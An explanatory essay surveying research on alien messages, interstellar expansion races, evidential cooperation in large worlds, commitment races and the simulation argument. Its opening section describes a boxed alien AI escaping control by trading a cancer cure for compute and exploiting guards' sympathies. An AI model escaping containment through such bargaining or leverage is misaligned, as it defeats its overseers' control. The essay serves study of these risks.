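In *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, Turchin describes an alien message containing the design for an AI that copies itself. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.) Whoever builds and runs the AI loses control of their planet, which the AI can then use to send the message on. The attack works only if aliens exist, AI is possible and the program is short enough to transmit. Turchin thinks dangerous messages might be common compared with harmless ones. One possible reason is that a message that turns its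 victims into transmitters would spread, while an ordinary greeting would not.

In *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, Hippke and Learned (2018) ask whether we could make an alien message safe. They point out that people could print a short text or a simple image and study it on paper. A longer message would need a computer. If the sender compressed it, for instance, the instructions for unpacking it would themselves be alien code.

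Hippke and Learned imagine the most careful test they can, in which the message is run on a computer in a box on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The message contains an AI that offers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power. The deal seems good, but accepting it starts a trade with no obvious limit. A guard with a dying daughter might accept worse terms. If news of the AI got out, a public movement might demand its release. They conclude that any constant chance of escape makes escape certain eventually. At 1% a year, the cumulative chance passes 50% after 69 years.

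This proves less than it seems to if the keepers control every copy of the message, because they could then switch the machine off after a week. But amateurs with their own antennas could receive a repeating signal, and SETI researchers have adopted a protocol under which they should share recordings with other scientists.

An alien sender would know nothing about our computers, so its message could hardly take one over the way a virus does. People would have to build or translate the program themselves, and they might do so if the sender promised them enough. If astronomers had received an AI program in the 1930s, they would have had decades to think about it before anyone could run it. To avoid giving recipients that much time, a sender could design a message that only a civilization with powerful computers would notice.

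Hippke and Learned consider the risk very small but not zero, expect the benefits to be large, and encourage people to read any message that arrives. That seems right for text and pictures, but the case is weaker for programs and depends on what would happen otherwise. Someone who was almost sure that Earth was about to build a misaligned AI might reasonably gamble on an alien one, since its makers could have been kind. Someone more hopeful about alignment would risk far more by doing so.

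### Head starts and speed

Suppose each civilization keeps whatever it reaches first. If both expand at the same speed but one started earlier, the border between them is a curved surface that bends around the latecomer. A civilization that expands faster can make up for a late start. For example, ignoring cosmic expansion, say one civilization expands at 90% of light speed, and a neighbour a billion light years away expands at 80% but started 100 million years earlier. They meet 487 million light years from the faster one's home, almost halfway.

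Seeing a neighbour is worse news than it might appear. Suppose astronomers spot a civilization 3 billion light years away just as it begins to expand, and Earth's probes leave the same day at the same speed. By Olson's formulas, Earth's descendants would end up with the following:

| Speed of both civilizations (share of light speed) | Galaxies Earth gets | Share of what it would get with no neighbour |
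|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 billion | 55% |
| 60% | 1.2 billion | 27% |
| 75% | 1.4 billion | 16% |
| 90% | 1.0 billion | 6% |
| 99% | 0.1 billion | 0.6% |

At 99% of light speed, the neighbour's frontier has already covered 99% of the distance to Earth by the time anyone here sees it start. Above about 75% of light speed, faster travel therefore helps the neighbour more than it helps Earth. Two such neighbours could cut Earth off in every direction. This requires speeds above about 76% of light speed if they appear at right angles in the sky, but only 29% if they appear on opposite sides.

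Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) calculates how fast a technologically mature civilization could travel, assuming it can convert matter entirely into energy. If it makes a fraction f of its available mass into probes and uses the rest to launch them, they leave at c√(1 − f²). That is 87% of light speed if half the mass goes into probes, and 99.5% if a tenth does.

Stopping is harder, since even with a perfect engine, a probe braking from 87% of light speed must start with at least 3.7 times the mass of its payload. By the same formula, a fusion rocket would need about 64,000 times. At very high speeds, dust and gas also heat and damage a probe. Every mature civilization faces these limits, so they probably expand at similar speeds, and most of the difference between neighbours would come from when they started.

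A civilization that is still improving its technology has good reason to wait, though. Over a billion light years, going faster by a billionth of light speed saves a year. Gathering fuel along the way can also lead to an earlier arrival. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes that reach a destination 200 light years away in 240 years. A poorer rival would take 361 years if it went directly, but only 214 if it first collected material from nearby stars. The richer group could have prevented this by claiming those stars too. If two groups leave the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans, Sandberg expects the richer one to win every target it wants.

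### Attack and defence across light years

All this assumes that whoever gets to a galaxy first can hold it. Olson argues that self-replicating machines could fill a galaxy faster than a rival could cross the space between galaxies, so the rival would find the whole galaxy defended. Sandberg argues that a defender could use scorched-earth tactics, wasting its stars rather than handing them over, so the invader would never recover the resources it used in the attack.

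Distance also gives the defender time. If a fleet sets out from 10 million light years away at 99% of light speed, light from its launch arrives about 100,000 years before the fleet does.

But scorched earth deters only an invader that wants the resources. An attacker that only wants to destroy a rival has an easier task, because its weapons don't need to slow down on arrival. A 1-kilogram object at 99.5% of light speed carries as much energy as about 190 megatons of TNT. A species that lives on a single planet could hardly survive many such impacts. A civilization spread over thousands of galaxies would lose only a small part of its territory at a time and could retaliate. Defence therefore probably has the advantage between two large civilizations, and attack has it when one side still lives on a single planet.

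If attack were generally easier than defence, civilizations might have to keep arming forever, whatever they cared about. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may have spread this way. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but there were more of them, and they took the land. Assadi thinks that a world government, strong coordination between separate powers or a strong defensive advantage could each prevent such a future. He credits Finnveden with observing that the problem returns whenever civilizations from different planets meet. No government could usefully rule across hundreds of millions of light years, so civilizations would have to rely on defence or agreement to prevent an evolutionary future.

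### Does racing use up what the racers want?

Competition might ruin resources before anyone can establish a border. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who land at an "oasis" such as a star, grow there, and launch seeds towards new oases. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first to land keeps it. Colonists' goals vary, and each colony acts on its own.

After enough generations, the colonists at the front are those whose behavior keeps them there. Suppose two seeds from each settlement survived on average. Some colonists could then launch earlier or fly faster, lose more seeds on the way, and still keep up their numbers, so they would become the new front. This continues until only one seed per settlement survives on average. The front then spends nearly everything on speed, and colonists who fall behind spend what they have on catching up. Hanson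 compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He notes that the model leaves out most ways for colonies to coordinate, as well as slower waves of colonists with other goals who might use the resources left behind.

The researcher Carl Shulman doubts that a civilization has to give up so much of what it values in order to race. He imagines two neighbouring civilizations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill space with people who lead rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread. The Eudaimonians can race exactly as the Locusts do, and start creating good lives once they have claimed the last reachable galaxies.

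In the meantime, the Eudaimonians' probes need to carry a few extra instructions. A probe already has to carry an AI, star maps and a large technical library, so Shulman guesses that the instructions add about a billionth to its data and slow it by perhaps a trillionth. By the time the Locusts have travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

How much that costs depends on how close together the two began. The faster side eventually wraps around the slower one and closes it in, at a distance of roughly the gap between their homes divided by the speed penalty. With homes 10 light years apart and a penalty of one in a trillion, that is 10 trillion light years, about 600 times farther than anything from Earth can travel. If both sides move at close to light speed and keep what they reach first, the Eudaimonians get these shares of the space:

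| How much slower the Eudaimonians are | Homes 10 light years apart | Homes a billion light years apart |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 50% | 50% |
| One part in 10 billion | 44% | 50% |
| One part in a billion | 3% | 50% |
| 1% | Almost nothing | 44% |

Shulman's guess therefore has to be fairly accurate if the rivals are two factions from the same part of the galaxy. If it is a thousand times too low, the Locusts get nearly everything. Against aliens a billion light years away, the Eudaimonians could tolerate even a 1% handicap. If the Locusts' half is worth nothing, an even split would be about half as good as a universe run entirely by Eudaimonians. It would be worse than that if the Locusts' half contains suffering.

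Hanson and Shulman disagree mostly about whether colonists can keep their goals. Hanson's selection effect works only if goals vary and selection acts on them over many generations. Shulman replies that digital copies can be checked against one another, so mutations would be far rarer than in living things. He adds that the race ends because cosmic expansion limits how far anyone can go. Colonists who can go no farther have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reach for fuel. Designers could also build patience into a probe, though it is rare in people.

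Sandberg's figures also suggest that sending probes at high speed would take relatively few resources. One solar system's mass would be enough to send over 500 billion tonnes of probes to each of a million billion stars at 96% of light speed. Long jumps between galaxies also mean fewer generations of probes, which leaves less time for selection. But he thinks rivals who have all reached the speed limit might still waste a great deal, either by launching endless extra probes for a small chance of winning or by using up resources that would be worth far more once the universe is colder. The senders would have to agree on rules before launch, because nobody could enforce them afterwards.

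### Borders, bargains and threats

The easiest settlement is for both sides to stop expanding where they meet. Neither has to trust the other as long as both believe that an attacker would lose more than it gained, and each can see whether the other has crossed the border.

Both civilizations could do better by trading. Suppose the neighbours run simulations full of suffering, and Earth's descendants would give up as much as 5% of their territory to end them. If the neighbours have an equal territory and would mind stopping only as much as losing 1% of it, then giving them 3%, in galaxies near the border, leaves both sides better off. Or the two could merge their goals by building a shared successor that gives weight to what each side wants. Assadi notes that an AGI could protect its goals from drift by correcting errors and restoring earlier versions of itself. If that is right, the successor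 might keep a bargain for a very long time.

The difficulty is checking. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how many messages a colony and its home galaxy could ever exchange before cosmic expansion cuts them off. If the colony is R light years away and its founders travelled at a fraction v of light speed, the number is

n = 16.6 billion / R − 1/v

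counting each direction separately. For the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, 6 million light years away, the answer is about 2,770. For a major supercluster 230 million light years away, it is around 70. For a frontier 375 million light years out, which probes at three quarters of light speed would reach in 500 million years, it is about 43. With no neighbours to stop it, a civilization that expanded at close to light speed would have seven eighths of its final volume in places that could never send even one message home.

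Outposts on either side of a border could talk fairly quickly by these standards, but they couldn't speak for their civilizations without authority granted long before. Nor could they see what was happening deep inside the other's territory. News of a broken promise might take hundreds of millions of years to arrive, and any punishment would take as long again. Promises about fleets or missing stars would be possible to verify eventually, because light carries the evidence. A promise not to run certain computations would be much harder to check, since the same machine could be running almost anything. Each side could place inspectors inside the other's territory, but their reports would be just as late. (Some coordination might need no messages at all, if each side can predict what the other will do.)

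War between two rational civilizations would be a failure to bargain, since they could divide the spoils in advance and avoid the destruction of fighting. Assadi lists hidden information and the inability to make binding commitments as obstacles to such deals, and signal delay makes both worse. A civilization whose latest view of its neighbour's interior is 300 million years old might badly misjudge that neighbour's strength.

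The power to burn a galaxy protects its owner from invasion, but the owner can also use it for extortion, by threatening to destroy the resources at the border unless its neighbor meets its demands. Others have little reason to threaten a civilization known never to give in. The danger is greatest when each side hopes to make the other back down and carries out its threat to protect its reputation.

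### What if humans never build superintelligence?

If humans never built superintelligence, they would face other civilizations without minds to match theirs. A person can hold fewer than ten things in mind at once, while a superintelligence might attend to millions. Soares's rough guess is a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower these humans, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would, and a 20% chance that humans would keep control of their part of the universe. Some takeovers might not be disasters, depending on the victors' values. Soares doesn't think humanity could actually hold back forever, and he supports delaying superintelligence until people know how to align it.

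The 4 to 1 odds are a weaker objection to restraint than they sound, because most of the loss would be very far in the future. If Earth's descendants stay at home, a neighbour has to cover the whole distance between them, which takes about twice as long as meeting halfway. In the slower of the two simulated cases, at least three quarters of arrivals would then come about a billion years from now or later, when Earth will be close to uninhabitable anyway. In the faster case, a quarter would come within about 400 million years. Even that is long enough for some 50 million billion people to have lived first, assuming 10 billion people alive at any time and lives of 80 years.

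So the risk of being overpowered removes only part of the benefit of restraint for humans who stay close to home. Humans who settled other stars without superintelligence would have more to lose, since they could survive long after Earth became uninhabitable. Early contact would also be more dangerous for them. A program they received could give them the superintelligence they had refused to build, so they would have to destroy the program or guard it indefinitely.

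None of this counts much against a pause. If neighbours are 500 million years from stopping Earth's expansion, a pause of 10,000 years would reduce Earth's eventual territory by about 0.003%, and a pause of a million years would reduce it by about 0.3%. Either pause would leave almost all of the 500 million years to build a superintelligence before anyone arrived.

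## Can our choices affect agents we will never meet?

In a very large universe, most civilizations are too far away for Earth's descendants ever to fight, trade with or see. Two proposals describe how they could cooperate anyway. In acausal trade, each side predicts what the other will do and acts on the prediction. In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an agent promotes the values of distant strangers because its choice to do so is evidence that similar strangers are promoting its own.

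### Predicting a partner or resembling one

Acausal trade requires a detailed model of the partner. Suppose two AIs know each other's source code, and each will cooperate only if it predicts that the other will. If the first AI predicts by simulating the second, it has to simulate the second AI simulating the first, and so on without end. *Acausal normalcy* suggests that each AI instead write an argument or a formal proof about the other, which can avoid the loop. Humans can hardly do this for an alien mind they know nothing about, so people mostly discuss acausal trade as something for superintelligences.

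ECL requires much less. Your decision only has to be evidence about the decisions of others, as in the prisoner's dilemma with a copy. Nobody has to identify a partner or check that it kept its side of a bargain.

The distinction between ECL and acausal trade is blurry, though. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, sees no difference in principle. To know what you can infer from your own cooperation about a mind similar but not identical to yours, you have to work out what that mind would do while it is trying to work out the same thing about you. So ECL may share some of the difficulties of acausal trade.

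### Oesterheld's argument

Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), introduced ECL with a game adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people get the same letter, and each has to answer C or D without talking to the others. Answering C gives every other player 2 dollars, and answering D gives you 5 dollars. D pays more whatever the others do, but if all twenty answer D, they get 5 dollars each, and if all twenty answer C, they get 38. If the twenty people think alike, your answering C is a sign that most of the others will too. (When Hofstadter tried a game like this on friends, 14 defected and 6 cooperated.)

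Oesterheld claims that we are playing this game with distant civilizations. This is true only if the universe is large enough to contain many agents who reason about such choices the way we do. Several well-supported physical theories imply that it is, the simplest being that space is infinite. If we add up value across the universe, we don't have to be sure of this, because, as with counting copies, the choice matters far more in a large universe.

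Trade also requires that some of these agents want different things from us, because there would be little to trade if everyone whose choices correlated with ours shared our values. Oesterheld thinks a decision theory is compatible with almost any goal, so an agent that wants only paperclips could follow evidential decision theory (EDT) just as a philanthropist could.

We can benefit distant agents only if they care about what happens in places they will never visit, and not just about their own experiences or their own planet. Most people's concerns are at least partly local. They would save a child drowning in front of them but give little to distant charities. Finnveden uses the term "universe-wide values" for values on which, if your actions affected enough distant worlds, those effects would matter more than anything you did nearby. ECL is mainly advice for people who hold such values,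 at least in part.

Finally, everyone has to gain from the exchange. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about suffering and lives where there is hardly any left. Reducing suffering further is worth 1 to them, but the same effort could create a happy, artistic society worth 100 to others. Elsewhere, someone who cares about art lives in a world that has plenty of it but also a lot of easily preventable suffering. If each promotes what the other values, both get far more of what they care about.

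We might help agents who can do nothing for us, and expect help from others whom we can't help. This is very unlike ordinary cooperation, where people try to make sure that those they help reciprocate.

### When helping strangers pays

Suppose there are two sets of values, and each agent can produce either 1 unit of value by its own standards or g units by the standards of agents with the other values. Besides you, N₁ agents share your values and N₂ hold the other values. If you help agents with the other values, the probability that an agent who shares your values also helps them rises by s, and the probability that an agent with the other values helps those who share yours rises by d.

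Your own values lose the 1 unit you would have produced, plus an expected s × N₁ units from like-minded agents who now also help strangers. They gain d × g × N₂ units from strangers who now help you. Helping is better when

d × g × N₂ > 1 + s × N₁

With a single stranger and no like-minded agents, this becomes d > 1/g. (With g at 10 and d equal to 2q − 1, this is the threshold found earlier for an imperfect copy.)

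When there are huge numbers of both kinds, the 1 hardly matters, and the condition is roughly

d / s > N₁ / (g × N₂)

So in a large universe, it makes little difference how strong the correlations are overall. What matters is how strongly your choice correlates with the choices of strangers, compared with the choices of agents who share your values. If the two groups are equally common and you can do three times as much for the strangers' values as for your own, d has to be at least a third of s. With a million agents of each kind and s at 1 percentage point, the results are:

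| Rise in the chance that each stranger helps you (d) | Units your values lose | Units your values gain | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 10,001 | 30,000 | +19,999 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 10,001 | 15,000 | +4,999 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 10,001 | 3,000 | −7,001 |

Oesterheld's calculation assumes that your decisions correlate perfectly with those of everyone involved. Under that assumption, your values get no priority over anyone else's, and the best choice is whatever produces the most good by everyone's standards combined.

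### Choosing a compromise

Real agents can divide their resources in endless ways, so they also need to settle on a particular division. Treutlein models this as a bargaining problem. Each of n agents lives in a separate part of the universe and has a type t, which covers both its values and its situation. The expected value for an agent of type t is

u(t→t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′→t)

Here u(t′→t) is the value that an agent of type t′ produces by the standards of type t, and p(t′ | t) is the probability an agent of type t assigns to any other agent being of type t′. The sum runs over all types, including t. When n is large, almost all the value comes from what other agents do. The formula assumes that value adds up across regions, so it doesn't apply to someone who cares about average happiness.

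One of Treutlein's examples shows why choosing a compromise is hard. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice gets one unit of value for each unit that either of them spends on her goals. Spending x units on Bob's goals in one region is worth √(2x) to him, so returns diminish within each region. If each spends only on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

They can do better if Alice spends a little on Bob's goals, where the first units are very productive, and Bob spends some of his resources on hers. The efficient plans have both regions spend the same amount y on Bob's goals. Alice then gets 15 − 2y and Bob gets 2√(2y), and neither loses by cooperating if y is between 1.25 and 2.5:

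| Plan | Spent on Bob's goals in each region | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for Alice | 1.25 | 12.5 | 3.16 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 1.85 | 11.3 | 3.84 |
| Best for Bob | 2.5 | 10 | 4.47 |

The Nash bargaining solution is the plan that maximizes the product of Alice's and Bob's gains. Treutlein thinks agents who can't talk could naturally settle on it, because it follows from a few plausible principles. But the mathematics also allows many other plans. Treutlein uses dependency equilibria, in which each agent's action is the best available given the evidence it provides about the others. Any plan that everyone prefers to ordinary selfish play can be a dependency equilibrium, and so can selfish play itself. The model therefore shows that cooperation is consistent, but not that anyone should expect it.

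A compromise among a larger group may also be unstable, because some members might do better by leaving it and making a deal among themselves. A deal between two agents can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

The gains also shrink quickly when agents doubt that they have partners. Suppose there are two types of agent, each type can use its resources for either type's goals, and returns grow with the square root of the resources used. If each type expects half of all agents to be of the other type, they should split their resources evenly, and everyone does 41% better than by acting alone. If each expects only a quarter of agents to be of the other type, they should give 10% of their resources to the other type's goals, and they gain just 5%. If each expects a tenth, they should give about 1% and they gain 0.6%. The gains fall this quickly because there are fewer partners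 and each partner gives less. They fall more slowly if returns diminish faster than a square root, as logarithmic returns do. Weak correlation has the same effect as a shortage of partners, because Treutlein counts an agent who doesn't correlate with you as one who can't help you.

### Finnveden's estimates

Finnveden guesses that our decisions give at least 10% as much evidence about the decisions of people with different values as about the decisions of people who share ours. Someone who adds up value across the universe should then care at least 10% as much about those other values as about their own. Finnveden mainly has in mind humans who want to fill the future with good things and humans who want above all to prevent suffering. Members of both groups have thought about evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) in similar ways, so the case that their decisions are correlated is unusually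 strong. Each group should help the other when that takes little sacrifice, and avoid gains that would greatly set back the other's goals.

Giving another group's goals a weight of 10% may change less than one would expect. With square-root returns, it justifies spending only about 1% of one's resources on those goals. The weight matters most where a small sacrifice does the other group a great deal of good.

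How an AI built on Earth treats alien civilizations may be such a case. For example, it could avoid wars with neighbours it meets or cooperate with civilizations it never meets. Finnveden estimates that ECL makes work on this 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. The multiplier depends heavily on how much we would have cared about aliens' values anyway. If ECL adds a weight of 10%, the multiplier is 1.5 for someone who already gave those values 20% and 11 for someone who gave them 1%. A high multiplier can therefore simply reflect a tiny starting value.

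ECL also makes it slightly less bad for aliens to settle Earth's share of space, because it gives their values some weight in their own right. If humanity disappears in the earlier case, where aliens recover 84% of that space but use it only 1% as well by human standards, giving their values a weight of 10% lowers the loss from over 99% to about 91%. A weight of one half would lower it to about 57%, and Finnveden would be surprised if the right weight for a random alien's values were higher than that.

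#### Why misaligned AIs are a harder case

A misaligned AI elsewhere could be a partner too, but Finnveden thinks our choices are much weaker evidence about what it does than about what evolved aliens do. Its mind and the decision it faces probably differ more from ours than theirs do. A civilization about to build superintelligence can decide, as we can, whether to build one that treats strangers well. An AI that has already taken over its planet is deciding how to use galaxies, and may know far more than we do about who else exists. It might also have no interest in distant places, or reject the reasoning behind ECL.

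Even if the correlation is real, it is unclear how we would help such AIs. One option is to build our own AI so that, if it turns out misaligned, it pursues goals that distant misaligned AIs would approve of. Nobody knows which changes would achieve this, and some could easily make things worse. Finnveden therefore expects ECL to reduce the value of preventing an AI takeover by less than half. It reduces the value of preventing other kinds of extinction by a similarly modest amount, so the two effects partly cancel when someone is choosing which to work on preventing.

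### Can evidence matter without causation?

Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) reject all of this because our actions cannot change what distant agents do. The philosopher David Lewis objected that following EDT amounts to managing the news, like an ostrich with its head in the sand. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) answer that to judge how well an action would turn out, you should consider only worlds in which you take it.

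Both theories face awkward cases. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of objections with replies by supporters of ECL, describes a bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The bet is about a proposition P, which states that the past was such as to cause you to choose Bet 2:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win 10 dollars | Lose 1 dollar |
| Bet 2 | Win 1 dollar | Lose 10 dollars |

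Ahmed argues that a follower of CDT should choose Bet 1, because you can't change the past and Bet 1 pays more whether P is true or false. But choosing Bet 1 is almost conclusive evidence that P is false, so anyone who chooses it should expect to lose a dollar, whereas anyone who chooses Bet 2 should expect to win one.

The usual objection to EDT uses a hypothetical in which smoking is harmless, but a medical condition causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer. EDT seems to imply that people who would enjoy smoking should abstain merely to avoid evidence that they have the condition. EDT's defenders reply that these people have already noticed their craving, so smoking would give them no further evidence of the condition. Philosophers remain divided. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% took the causal side in Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and about 20% took the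 evidential side.

A follower of CDT could still accept a small part of ECL. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, the universe keeps splitting into branches that contain near-copies of us. If we make a commitment before a split, we cause all the later copies to keep it. We can't affect aliens who already exist in this way, so this argument gives no reason to take their values into account.

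The earlier argument based on the higher stakes under EDT applies here too. But the supporters who listed the objections are uncomfortable using it on anyone who is nearly certain of CDT, and they rely on the claim that such certainty isn't justified.

### Whose choices are like ours?

Oesterheld argues that the number of agents can make up for weak or rare correlations between our choices and those of aliens. Suppose 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us, but a billion do, and our cooperation raises each one's chance of cooperating by one percentage point. We should then expect 10 million more of them to cooperate. If the agents' choices are mostly independent of one another, it is nearly certain that a great many will cooperate, so we aren't gambling on a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

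But in the formula above, large numbers multiply the losses as well as the gains. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't, at least if they are humans or early AIs. If our choices were 100 times more correlated with those of like-minded agents than with those of other agents, and both groups were equally common, we should help the others only where we could do them more than 100 times as much good as we could do for like-minded agents, so ECL would hardly ever change what anyone did.

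Finnveden considers both sides. The argument for ECL reads much the same whatever your values are, so your response to it should be about equally good evidence about everyone who considers it. But you already know something about how people in general respond to such arguments, so your own decision may mostly add evidence about agents who are especially like you, and sharing your values could be part of being like you. Because of this uncertainty, Finnveden settles on "at least 10%", a figure based on intuition rather than measurement.

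Some agents might also do the opposite of what we do, so that our cooperation makes them defect. Oesterheld doubts that there are many. If you learned that a randomly chosen agent had cooperated, you would probably raise your estimate of how many others do. Agents also can't all be opposites of one another, because among any three who each either cooperate or defect, at least two must make the same choice.

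A more practical difficulty is that real decisions have no option labelled "cooperate". Humans might be choosing how to train an AI while a distant civilization chooses what to do with a star cluster. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* replies that they all face the same abstract choice of whether to commit to promoting the values of everyone who makes the same commitment. One commenter doubts that humans can make such a commitment today. If you later make a real sacrifice, that is evidence about what others facing similar sacrifices will do, but perhaps not about whether anyone made a commitment years before.

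These doubts are serious enough that nobody should rest a large decision on ECL alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview*, which lists most of the work on the subject, states that ECL is not currently one of the Center's research priorities. People who take the idea seriously still think a lot could depend on it. Oesterheld guesses that acting on it is worth as much as having 1.5 to 5 times the resources. The AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that working out what ECL implies for AI, and whether anyone can act on it, is worth 5 to 10% as much as solving alignment. He later thought the guesses behind this estimate were too low.

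### What do the strangers want?

To cooperate with distant agents, we would need to know what would help them. If alien values formed small, isolated clusters, a plan that slightly misjudged them might benefit nobody. Oesterheld thinks alien values may lie closer together, as human moral views do. If so, a plan that missed one group's values would probably satisfy another's, and we don't need to benefit any particular species.

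Some guesses about what aliens value are fairly safe. Finnveden expects most of them to prefer more space to less, and cooperative neighbours to hostile ones. Suffering may be another common concern, because pain alone can make a future bad, whereas a good future might have to satisfy many complicated wishes peculiar to one species. In one of Finnveden's examples, ten times as many agents share your view of suffering as share your view of a good future, but their choices correlate with yours half as strongly. ECL would then multiply the value of preventing suffering, relative to creating good futures, by five.

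Oesterheld would leave most of the details to a future AI that reasons well about decisions. Such an AI could work out a compromise far better than we can, and drop the idea if it found there was nobody to cooperate with.

Alignment would still matter in that case, because each AI's original goals affect what the compromise is. A paperclip maximizer that accepted ECL would therefore lead to a different compromise than an aligned AI would. If m equally powerful civilizations join, each determines 1/m of the goals that all m AIs pursue, so its total influence is as large as if its own AI had ignored the others.

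### Knowledge that destroys influence

Your choice is evidence only about things you don't already know. Oesterheld imagines that, before you mail Hofstadter your decision to cooperate, a postal worker who is almost never wrong tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Your choice now gives you hardly any new evidence about theirs, so you may as well defect. The postal worker has told all the others something similar, and they reason the same way, so everyone earns less than if they hadn't been told.

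When psychologists had people play a prisoner's dilemma, 97% defected if told that the other player had defected and 84% if told that the other player had cooperated, but only 63% defected if they weren't told. The usual explanation is that people are being irrational, but we would also expect this result if some players treat their own choice as evidence of what the other player will choose.

A distant superintelligence that had already worked out what humans do could no longer influence our actions, so ECL would give it no reason to help us. This could be a serious problem for ECL.

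One possible solution is to be "updateless", which means doing whatever you would have committed to before you learned the inconvenient fact. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you 10,000 dollars, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 4,950 dollars on average. An updateless agent therefore pays on tails, even though by then it has nothing to gain. In the same way, it would keep cooperating after hearing from the postal worker. But an agent gets the full benefit only if it becomes updateless before it learns too much, so it has a reason to hurry.

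### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that this hurry could be disastrous. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Agents who care only about consequences are in a similar position whenever they bargain. Whoever commits first to a demand can get more, because the others then do best by giving in. So each wants to commit early, although all would be better off if everyone thought for longer before committing. A commitment counts as first if the other agents learn of it before making their own, even if it is made later in time. Agents who predict each other can learn of commitments this way across any distance.

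In Kokotajlo's main example, two AGIs each decide early on to punish anyone who makes unfair demands. One defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, and the other by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have gained. When they meet many years later, each regards the other as a bully, and they go to war. For Alice and Bob, the two rules give almost the same result, with Alice getting 11.308 under the first and 11.304 under the second, but they could still fight over the difference if they were rigidly committed to different rules.

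One objection is that any agent clever enough to be dangerous would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that agents are under pressure to commit before they become that clever. AIs might also be able to bind themselves by changing their own code, which people can't do. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) at first argued that a superintelligence could resist such influence by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Its author then reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the solution might keep a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster.

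It is less clear that ECL itself leads to such races. If your choice is evidence about what similar agents do, grabbing an advantage early is evidence that they are too. Finnveden thinks ECL might therefore discourage premature commitments, which would be a reason to spread the idea of ECL.

Finnveden nevertheless suggests it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both they and we are more competent. An early system could commit to a foolish bargaining rule, or learn facts about other civilizations that reduced its influence over them. Either mistake might be impossible to undo. Alignment alone wouldn't prevent these mistakes, because an AI with good values could still be bad at this kind of reasoning.

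Some supporters of ECL see a risk in waiting, because they think an AI's influence over similar agents may shrink as it learns. On their view, it should hear of ECL early and perhaps commit to cooperating soon. A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* instead proposes making AI good at philosophy first and letting it solve decision theory before it takes any step with such high stakes. That would be safer if an AI could study the general theory without finding out what particular civilizations had done, but nobody has shown how to do this.

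## Does the chance that we are simulated change which outcomes matter?

Distant agents can at most resemble or predict us, whereas simulators would control our whole world. How much this should change the ranking of futures depends on how likely it is that we are simulated, and on how many simulated people are making the same choices as we are.

### Bostrom's argument

In 2003, Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilizations at our stage die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of those that could run them want to, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation.

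The argument assumes that a computer carrying out the same processes as a brain would be conscious, and that computing power will be plentiful. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (Greene, 2018) gives what it calls a conservative estimate that one advanced computer could simulate all of human history a million times a second.

Let f_p be the fraction of civilizations at our stage that survive long enough to run such simulations, f_i the fraction of those that want to, and n the average number that each interested civilization runs. If every history, real or simulated, contains about the same number of people, the simulated fraction of people with experiences like ours is

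f_sim = f_p f_i n / (f_p f_i n + 1)

Suppose one civilization in 100 survives (f_p), one in 100 of the survivors is interested in simulating histories like ours (f_i), and each interested civilization runs a million such simulations. There are then 100 simulated histories for every real one, and 99% of people like us are simulated. To bring that share down to 1%, f_p × f_i would have to be as low as one in 100 million.

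The last step is a principle of indifference. If you can't tell whether you are simulated, the probability that you are should equal the simulated share of all people. Bostrom doesn't conclude that we are simulated, because he isn't sure that many simulations exist. He originally divided his confidence about equally among the three alternatives, and Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* cites a later figure of around 20% for the third.

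### Would simulators choose the years before AGI?

Brian Tomasik suggests in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) that simulators who could pick any period might be especially interested in the years just before superintelligence, because so much of what follows depends on them. According to a forum post, *Our Reality*, a superintelligence that expects to meet others in space would also want to know what they value and how much of its resources to devote to defence. There are far fewer possible evolved species than possible superintelligences, so it could investigate by simulating many such species and seeing what they build.

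Another reason to stop a simulation at about this point is the computing power needed to continue it. Simulating a planet-sized computer probably takes a computer at least as large, so the amount needed rises steeply once the simulated people start building such computers.

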